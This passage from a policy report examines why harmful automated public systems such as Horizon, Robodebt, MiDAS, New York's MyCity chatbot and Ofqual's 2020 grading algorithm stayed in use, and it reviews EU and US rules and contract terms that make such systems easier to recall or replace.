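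The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years after that, which may be why Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* gives 2015 as the last year. The Post Office stopped after a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it in July 2013 that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of in Horizon. Six years later, in a case brought by about 555 postmasters, the High Court ruled that Horizon's errors could have caused the losses.

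The prosecutions ended without any change of software, vendor or contract. The Post Office only had to stop treating Horizon's figures as proof of a crime, which it could have done in 2000.

Retiring Horizon is much harder. Fujitsu's contract dates from July 1999 and was originally worth about £847 million. The Post Office extended it to March 2026 for £63 million because its own replacement was late, according to a March 2025 notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*. A November 2025 notice with the same title added another year for £41 million, with the option of a further six to twelve months if the handover needed them. Fujitsu could therefore still be running Horizon in March 2028. The contract's total value has reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original.

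The rules that governed this contract allow such an extension if changing supplier is impractical and the extension adds no more than half the original contract's value. The Post Office compared only the latest £41 million with the original value, and got 4.8 percent. Because the limit applies to each extension separately, a buyer can keep the same supplier for decades through a series of small extensions, as long as its aim is not to evade the rules.

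In both notices the Post Office argued that it could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier". Horizon combines five systems and uses outdated versions of programming languages. But in August 2025, between the two notices, the Post Office published *Horizon Replacement Services* (2025), which invited companies to take on the existing system on a "walk in and take over" basis. The two positions are compatible if a handover is possible but takes a year or more to arrange. In that case, the Post Office might have left Fujitsu years ago if it had started preparing after the 2019 judgments.

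The Post Office tried to build a replacement for Horizon. The budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The consultancy Accenture will now take over the old system, but Fujitsu will stay until a date for its exit is agreed, according to the Post Office's announcement. The contract for new tills was also late. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported the latest delay on 30 June, and the Post Office has since signed the contract. It promised in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* to introduce the tills in phases but gave no date for switching Horizon off. The tender envisaged the new operator running Horizon until June 2031, when the system would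 be almost 32 years old, with a possible extension to June 2033.

Fujitsu does not seem to have obstructed any of this. Its director Paul Patterson told MPs in January 2026 that Horizon was an "end-of-life product" that still had bugs, and that Fujitsu had extended the contract only because the government and the Post Office asked, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He was answering an accusation that the company was living off the British state, so he had reason to present it as reluctant. But the Post Office's notices also attribute the extensions to technical dependence and a late replacement, so a customer can be locked into a product that its vendor would like to stop supplying.

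### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person could not produce old payslips, the scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across the year.

The error is easy to reproduce. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit for the next 13. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$550 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the scheme calculates that she should have received

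550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

a fortnight. It then demands 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, that she never owed.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government persisted until November 2019. That month it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

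A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and says the scheme ended in 2020. That date probably refers to the whole scheme, since income averaging alone stopped being enough to establish a debt in November 2019.

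About two-thirds of the scheme's 52 months came after 2016. If the government had raised debts at an even rate, about 290,000 of the 433,000 people would have received theirs after public criticism became intense. The true share may be higher, because the scheme started small and became largely automatic only in late 2016.

The government had launched the scheme to save billions of dollars, as The New Daily (2023) reported, and the federal budget already included the expected savings, so stopping looked expensive. If a budget includes A$1 billion in expected recoveries over four years, ministers who cancel the scheme have to fill a A$1 billion gap, even if nobody owed the money. Officials who doubted the scheme therefore had to argue against a figure that the treasury had already accepted.

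The people who received the debts had few ways to force a binding decision. Tribunal members ruled from 2017 onwards that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but these rulings cancelled only individual debts and did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal could have produced a binding ruling, but the government did not appeal, so it could keep the scheme despite losing repeatedly.

### Michigan's fraud system

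The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced the state's old software for unemployment benefits in October 2013. It looked for differences between what employers and claimants had reported, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, which produced the same kind of error as in Australia. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds to collect it.

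Lawyers for some of the accused sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that August. Its own review, finished in 2017, found that 85 percent of about 40,000 findings made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it far too high, perhaps because staff were working from the same misleading information.

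Michigan ended the automatic findings but kept using MiDAS for ordinary claims. It hired Deloitte to build a successor seven years later, in 2022. The vendor's contract and the programme's funding evidently did not stop the state from quickly changing the harmful function. It acted within four months of the lawsuit, although it had a financial reason to keep the function, since the penalties went into one of the agency's own funds. Compensation took much longer, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement only in 2022, after years of arguing that the victims could not claim damages.

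### New York's chatbot

MyCity is the only one of these cases that involved generative AI. New York City launched the chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising owners to break the law, for example by answering that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

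Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that it was a pilot and would improve. The city added stronger warnings to the page. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said closing it would help fill a gap in the city's budget.

A trial can also stay in use despite evidence against it. The chatbot had no large group of dependent users and cost only about half a million dollars, and the city already had web pages and staff who could answer the same questions. Calling it a pilot helped to protect it, because people expect errors in a pilot. The city decided to close it only after a change of mayor. This fits Lewis's finding that agencies are more vulnerable when a different party holds the presidency, although both mayors were elected as Democrats.

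No public count exists of the businesses that followed the chatbot's advice, or of the workers and tenants harmed as a result. A waiter whose employer took his tips would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Each victim of Horizon or Robodebt, by contrast, received a demand for money and had a record of who sent it.

### Four days in August 2020

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results to decide how many of its pupils would receive each grade. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a university place.

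Pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. Almost 40 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the grading algorithm and gave pupils their teachers' estimates, unless the algorithm's grade was higher.

The harm in this case was unusually easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the official grade with the teacher's. Parents, schools and journalists supported them, and many needed a university place within days. If the Post Office's 11,785 compensated claimants had suffered their losses evenly over the 20 years before the High Court's judgments, about 11 a week would have been affected, scattered across thousands of branches, where each could believe that nobody else had the problem.

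Ofqual also had a substitute ready, because it had already collected teachers' grades for use in the algorithm. Scotland had dropped a similar adjustment on 11 August, so ministers in London had a recent example to copy. The teachers' generous grades raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. The government accepted these problems because keeping the algorithm had become politically impossible.

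### What caused the delays

Budget status clearly contributed to the delay only in Robodebt, where the expected savings were much larger than the scheme's running costs and were the obstacle to ending it. In New York, a budget shortage helped end the chatbot. In Michigan, the agency changed the harmful function while the budget and contract continued. Ofqual's algorithm was built for a single year, so no future budget was at stake.

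The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu affected the evidence in its prosecutions, though it did little to prevent the Post Office from ending them. Until an extension agreed in November 2024, the contract obliged Fujitsu to support prosecutions and other litigation, so the company that knew most about Horizon's bugs also had to help show that the system's figures were reliable. A postmaster who suspected a bug had no access to the records needed to prove it, and the Post Office had little reason to look for evidence that would undermine its cases.

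This is the most worrying parallel with a platform such as Maven. If users suspect that a vendor's software has corrupted a result, they may need the vendor's engineers to investigate, and the vendor could lose the contract over what they find. An agency can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping its own logs and hiring independent testers, but the Post Office's experience suggests that it must also want to know whether the software is at fault.

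Officials denied errors longest where admitting them would have reopened old cases. If an agency has wrongly accused 100 people and would have to pay each of them £100,000, admitting the fault would cost £10 million. If it denies the fault and wrongly accuses another 900 people, admitting it later would cost £100 million, and the officials who issued the earlier denials would have more to explain. The longer the agency waits, the more reason each official has to leave the admission to a successor. A military command could have the same reason not to admit that a targeting tool had caused past deaths.

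Branches still use Horizon because they have no substitute, but this does little to explain the prosecutions. The Post Office told The Independent that it was "simply not possible to turn off Horizon overnight", which is plausible for a network of 11,500 branches with nine million customer sessions a week. Money is less likely to be an obstacle now, because the UK government's *Government response* promises up to £483 million over two years to modernise the Post Office, including replacing Horizon.

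How quickly a harmful function ends seems to depend most on the position of the people harmed. Pupils won in days because there were many of them, they acted together and the public believed them. Postmasters and benefit claimants were accused of dishonesty, which made their complaints easier to dismiss. They also had to fight an institution that held the records and could pay for years of litigation. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, since in the pupils' case there was also a ready substitute for the automated system. But Robodebt had a substitute too, because officials could have gone back to checking people's actual earnings, and averaging still ended only after three years of public criticism.

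### What older systems can show about AI

Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules. These cases are good evidence of how officials respond to complaints, because those responses depend more on budgets, careers and the law than on the technology. The cases are weaker evidence of how long it takes to find or correct a fault in a language model.

Once a court had rejected income averaging, the Australian government could search for every debt that relied on it. A language model's bad advice is harder to trace because no single line of code produces it, and the model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. An agency that had saved the model's answers could search them for errors, but someone would have to judge each answer. Without saved answers, the agency might never identify the people affected.

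Outsiders can test a public chatbot much more easily than they could have tested Horizon. The Markup found MyCity's errors by asking it questions, without seeing its code or training data. It published them five months after the chatbot's launch, whereas Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* describes an investigation first published in 2009, ten years after Horizon's rollout. Journalists cannot test a system that runs on a secret network, such as Maven, and a person whom Maven wrongly marked as a target would probably never learn of the mistake.

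### Searching for a wider count

Like GAO's lists of ageing systems, these notorious cases are not a representative sample. The table probably misses most systems that agencies found faulty and switched off early, since those rarely attract an inquiry. It also omits systems whose errors nobody has discovered.

*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, is probably the widest count of withdrawn systems. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The reasons included protests, press investigations, lawsuits and doubts within government about whether a system worked, so agencies sometimes withdraw systems without a national scandal.

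The study cannot give a hazard rate, because nobody knows how many comparable systems were running at the same time. That number could eventually come from the registers of algorithms that several governments now publish, and US agencies' AI inventories have included a category for retired uses. But most of these lists are only a few years old, and an inventory that records a retirement without the date of the first complaint cannot be used to work out how long the agency took to act.

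## Rules and contract terms that keep an exit open

Postmasters and benefit claimants waited years for relief, partly because nobody outside the agency could quickly force it to stop. Laws can give an outsider that power, while contract terms and good design can make stopping cheaper. An agency has to pay for most of these protections before it knows whether its system is faulty.

### What an exit is worth

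Suppose an agency sees a 20 percent chance that a new system has a serious defect. Keeping a defective system would cost $120 million in harm and compensation. Leaving it would cost $20 million, but only if the agency had already spent $10 million on preparations, such as testing a substitute and keeping its data in a usable form. Without the preparations, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

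0.2 × 120 = 24.

With them, it is

10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14.

The exit saves $100 million if there is a defect, so its expected saving is $20 million, for an outlay of $10 million. In general, an exit is worth arranging if

p × (L − X) > K,

where p is the chance of a defect, L the loss from staying, X the cost of leaving and K the cost of the preparations. Here the exit pays if the chance of a defect is above 10/(120 − 20), or 10 percent. The earlier switching rule is for an office that already knows a better system exists, but this one applies while the office is still uncertain.

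An exit is worth much less if the agency notices the defect late. Suppose the $120 million of harm builds up over two years at $5 million a month. If the agency finds the defect after 12 months, only $60 million of harm is left to prevent. Leaving still costs $20 million, so the exit saves $40 million. The expected saving is then $8 million, which no longer covers the cost of the preparations. To break even, the agency has to find the defect within ten months, so the cost of a useful exit includes monitoring.

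The exit may also fail when the agency needs it, for instance because the substitute has the same fault. If the exit works only half the time, and the agency otherwise has to stay and bear the full loss, the expected saving in the original example falls to $10 million, which equals the cost of the preparations.

Officials have a reason to underinvest in keeping an exit open even when it is worth the cost. The $10 million comes out of this year's budget, and four times out of five no defect appears, so the money looks wasted.

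### Recall powers in European law

The EU's AI Act gives outside authorities the power to remove an AI system from use. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force, but a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed several of the duties that matter most here.

Under the act, a recall takes back or disables a system that users already have, while a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching the market. The provider is normally the company that developed the system. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police and those used to decide who receives public benefits.

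| Part of the act | Who acts | What they must or can do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the act's rules | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Suspend use and report the problem if the system appears to endanger health, safety or rights | The same dates |
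| Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | Investigate a risky system and order its correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 75a to 75c | The European Commission's AI Office | Inspect, order compliance and impose fines | 2 August 2026 |

National authorities can already order a recall, but only for breaking rules that apply today, such as the act's bans on certain practices. They will have many more rules to enforce from December 2027. The EU said in the amendment that it delayed these rules because technical standards were late and some national enforcement authorities had not been set up on time.

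Once an authority finds a violation, the operator has at most 15 working days, or about three weeks, to correct, withdraw or recall the system. By comparison, the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or recall the system itself and notify the other member states. They normally have three months to object before the measure counts as justified across the EU. One country could therefore remove a dangerous system within weeks while agencies elsewhere kept using it.

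The AI Office supervises systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If a company fails to carry out an order, the office can fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it doesn't comply. For a company with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. The fines give vendors a strong incentive to comply, but they don't help a public agency that has no substitute for the system.

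If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties begin in December 2027, the act covers that system only after a significant change to its design. This exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on sale, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits office could start using such a system just before the December 2027 deadline and have two years and eight months before the duties applied to it.

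This exemption could discourage safety patches. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault might count as a significant change to the design, and the vendor would then have to meet all the requirements at once. Small corrections probably don't count as significant, but a vendor that is unsure has a reason to leave the old design alone.

The act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no European authority could use it to recall NATO's version of Maven. It would generally cover a police force that used the same software to investigate crime.

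Nobody knows yet whether these powers work, because the main duties have not taken effect. The short deadline is promising in theory because it gives the decision to someone other than the agency that would have to admit a mistake.

### The American duty to stop non-compliant AI

The United States relies mainly on instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators and a way for people to appeal. If a use does not meet them, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI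 functionality".

That wording fits the Post Office and Michigan cases, where the harmful function could end while the software stayed in place. An agency would have to switch off only the AI feature, not the whole system. OMB also covered AI already in use, with no exemption like Europe's for older systems.

OMB's memo excluded software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. An American agency could therefore repeat that error in a conventional program without triggering the duty to stop.

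OMB stated that the memo creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by a system cannot enforce it either. The agency polices its own compliance, mainly through its chief AI officer, who must also "champion" the agency's AI goals. Someone who was not involved in developing the system must review the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The more an agency depends on a system, the more easily it can make the second argument. The Nunn-McCurdy law and the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude had the same weakness. OMB does limit waivers by requiring the officer to renew each one every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

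Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but OMB set no maximum scale or duration. New York's chatbot was still officially a pilot while it gave wrong legal advice, so it would be useful to add a firm end date.

The Department of Homeland Security has since given itself a broader power to waive its AI rules. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that a directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply to waivers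 of the safeguards in M-25-21. Waivers of the department's own additional bans may have no such outside check.

OMB also excluded AI that is part of a national security system, which leaves out Maven and the classified uses of Claude. Separate Pentagon and intelligence policies govern those systems.

### What agencies did at the deadline

The April deadline is the nearest thing to a test of a general duty to stop. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which gave the most detailed account, said it had documented safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four uses or moved them back to a stage before deployment. If those four were not among the 90, the department pulled back about 4 percent of its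 high-impact uses. It may have done so because they lacked paperwork rather than because they were dangerous.

The Labor Department also said it had paused or discontinued any AI use that fell below the federal standard, and NASA said it had removed uses that did not comply, but neither said how many. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its new inventory listed a former high-impact pilot as retired.

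Some agencies avoided the required safeguards by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since a tool that sorts records may not decide anything about a person. But reclassifying a system is much easier than fixing or replacing it, so agencies have an incentive to read the definition of "high-impact" narrowly.

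The definition of high-impact AI remains contested. In August the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). In September the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, after the agency had reported none (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

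Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Missing the deadline seems to have had no immediate consequence. Waivers were rare, and FedScoop found one in use at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

The yearly inventories may prove more useful than the deadline, because recalling a model requires a list of where it runs. But *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. An official recalling a common chatbot might learn which agencies use it but not which offices. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory.

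### Terms that make a contract easier to leave

A legal duty to stop is hard to carry out if the vendor holds the data and nobody has planned a substitute. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers these obstacles. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them under an option. Like its companion memo, it exempts national security systems.

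OMB requires contract terms that keep switching vendors from becoming prohibitively expensive. It suggests terms that have the vendor pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and make prices and licences transparent. No public count appears to exist of how many contracts contain such terms, or how many agencies have used them to leave a vendor.

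| Term | Who can use it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | The government | Payment for completed work and the vendor's reasonable closing costs | Anthropic apparently lost its federal contracts within a week, but removing Claude took seven months |
| Expiry date | Either side | Repeated negotiations and less certainty for the vendor | The Post Office kept extending its Horizon contract because no replacement was ready |
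| Portable data and prompts | The agency and its next vendor | Export tools, storage and wider licence rights | Maven kept its data connections when it changed models, but developers had to rebuild workflows |
| Exit plan | The office that runs the system | Staff time and rehearsals | The Pentagon could return to its old travel system when the new one failed because the old one still worked |
| Return to an earlier version | The agency or vendor | Computing capacity for the old version | OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o three days after a faulty update |

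Termination for convenience lets the US government end a contract without accusing the vendor of doing anything wrong. Standard federal contracts contain such a clause, but officials have to negotiate one into an "other transaction" agreement. The clause also limits what the government owes. If an agency ends a two-year, $24 million service contract after six months, it would typically pay about $6 million plus reasonable closing costs, but not the vendor's lost profit on the rest. The clause helps less if the agency has paid for licences in advance. It also ends only the legal relationship, so staff still have to manage without the product.

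An expiry date forces a decision that officials might otherwise put off. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported that several government-wide AI deals, including those for Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini, were due to end in September 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, had just reached a new agreement with OpenAI. That agreement lasts 27 months, so it should end around December 2028 (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*).

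The new agreement also replaces a flat fee with a charge for actual use, which makes it easier to leave gradually. An agency that moves half its work to another model immediately saves about half its bill, whereas under a flat fee it would save nothing until the contract ended. Discounts can make leaving harder, because an agency that builds its routines around a cheap service may have to accept a higher price later. OMB lists exclusive discounts and minimum spending requirements among the practices that push agencies towards a single vendor.

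Contracts need to define portability in detail, because an agency that gets back only its original documents loses its prompts, workflows, record of the model's errors, and the past answers it would need to identify people harmed. For the imagined summary tool, the contract could require the vendor to hand over all of these every month in a common format. A new vendor could then test its model on real cases before the old contract ended, though the prompts would still need rewriting.

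OMB also asks agencies to set criteria for retiring a system, where practicable. Setting them in advance would help with the problem that kept Horizon's faults hidden, because officials would not have to decide under pressure whether an error was serious enough to admit. Suppose the commands together produce 3,000 summaries a month and accept one missing casualty figure per 10,000 summaries. They could suspend the tool after three omissions in a month. If staff find every omission, the accepted error rate would lead to a suspension about once in 23 years. If the rate rose tenfold, the chance of a suspension in the first month would be about 58 percent.

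The agency must be able to test the system with its own data, which OMB says the vendor should not be able to see. This directly addresses the conflict of interest Fujitsu had at the Post Office. OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one fails, although that is probably the easiest exit in the memo.

An exit plan is reliable only if it has been rehearsed recently. Suppose 20 people in each of a hundred commands spent half a day, twice a year, writing summaries without the AI tool. These rehearsals would show which commands could no longer do the work by hand. They would take 2,000 working days a year and, at $150,000 per person per year, cost about $1.4 million annually.

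### When protective terms drive vendors away

GSA has tried to write some protections into a standard clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency issued the clause for immediate use in new contracts. The clause became mandatory on 19 October. An earlier draft drew on M-25-22, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

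The March draft would have required vendors to grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). Such a licence protects an agency from being cut off by its vendor, but it would not make leaving any easier. It could also hamper a recall, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault might have no contractual right to make the agency stop using the model.

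GSA revised the clause after two rounds of public comments, but industry is still uneasy. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, warning that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. Vendors have an interest in lighter terms, but if the clause reduces the number of vendors, an agency that wants to leave one will have fewer alternatives.

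Short contracts raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a vendor must spend $30 million on cleared staff and a special version of its model, and expects to earn $12 million a year before that expense. A two-year contract brings in $24 million, so the vendor loses $6 million unless the government renews. The vendor might refuse the work or charge more. A three-year contract would bring in $36 million and cover the investment. The government could instead pay $10 million of the set-up cost itself and keep the contract at two years, leaving the vendor a $4 million profit.

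There is little evidence on how often short contracts deter AI companies. One did not deter OpenAI, which accepted a Pentagon prototype agreement that initially lasted about a year and committed less than $2 million. But OpenAI could spread much of its investment over hundreds of millions of commercial users and hope for larger government contracts later. A small company building a tool only for the military could do neither.

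### Modular design and spare models

Since 2019, US defence law has required major new weapon programmes to follow a "modular open systems approach" as far as practicable. Under this approach, engineers divide the system into components that connect through openly defined interfaces, so that another company can replace one component without redesigning the rest. It is unclear how far the rule applies to Maven, because Maven may never have gone through the formal approvals that trigger it for major programmes.

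The approach takes extra design work at the start, and the government needs the right to use the interfaces. In an AI system, an interface between the platform and the model would let the platform send the same request to any of several models. Maven evidently had enough flexibility of this kind to change models within months. A similar interface between the platform and its data sources would make the platform itself easier to replace, but Palantir has less reason to want one, so the government has to ask for it while companies are still competing for the contract.

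The Pentagon has made more visible progress with spare models. Vincent reported that Emil Michael called the reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because he worried that the chosen model might fall behind its competitors. His "number one idea" was to have several, since the leading company can change from month to month. A spare for emergencies has to meet a stricter standard than an alternative kept for better performance. It must be approved for the same network and tested on the same tasks, and it must not share the original model's fault.

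GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, shows how long it can take to add even ordinary alternatives. Officials introduced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Gemini remained the only model for nearly nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent, and Claude never did.

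An official told Vincent that the department would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The three models now on GenAI.mil are approved for sensitive unclassified data, so they cannot replace a model on a secret network. Another official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no programming interface, so a person can switch chatbots in seconds, but an office's own software cannot send requests to the ones on GenAI.mil if its usual model fails.

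Users can also become attached to one vendor inside a portal that offers several. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs, which are chatbots that a user sets up for a particular task. Vincent describes staff using them for repeated work such as filling in travel forms. If thousands of people build custom GPTs, removing ChatGPT would mean rebuilding them in another product, even with Gemini and Grok available in the same portal.

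Every extra model needs security reviews and tests. Suppose a vendor updates its model every two months and a team needs three weeks to test each version. One model then takes 18 weeks of testing a year, and three take 54, which is more than one team can do. An office that cannot afford a second team might fully test only its main model and a spare, or update the spare less often. Each model also gives attackers another target, and a spare that nobody has tested for a year may be unsafe to switch to.

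The benefit of a second model depends on whether the two models fail separately. Suppose each model has about a 10 percent chance each year of a defect serious enough to suspend it. If the defects are independent, the chance that both models have one is about 1 percent. But if half of the risk comes from a shared weakness, such as similar training data, the chance is about 5 percent. A second model then halves the risk of having no usable model, which may still be worth paying for, but it doesn't guarantee a working spare. For the most important tasks, a manual method or a simple rule-based program may be a better spare because it is less likely to fail in the same way as the main model.

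Interchangeable models can also make users more dependent on the platform that hosts them, because users who can switch models inside Maven have less reason to leave it. This risk is lower with GenAI.mil because the Pentagon controls the portal, so competition among the models there strengthens the government's bargaining position rather than a contractor's. The Pentagon could gain some of the same advantage with Maven by owning the prompts, the test results and the interface to the models, and by keeping at least one approved way to use a model outside Palantir's software.
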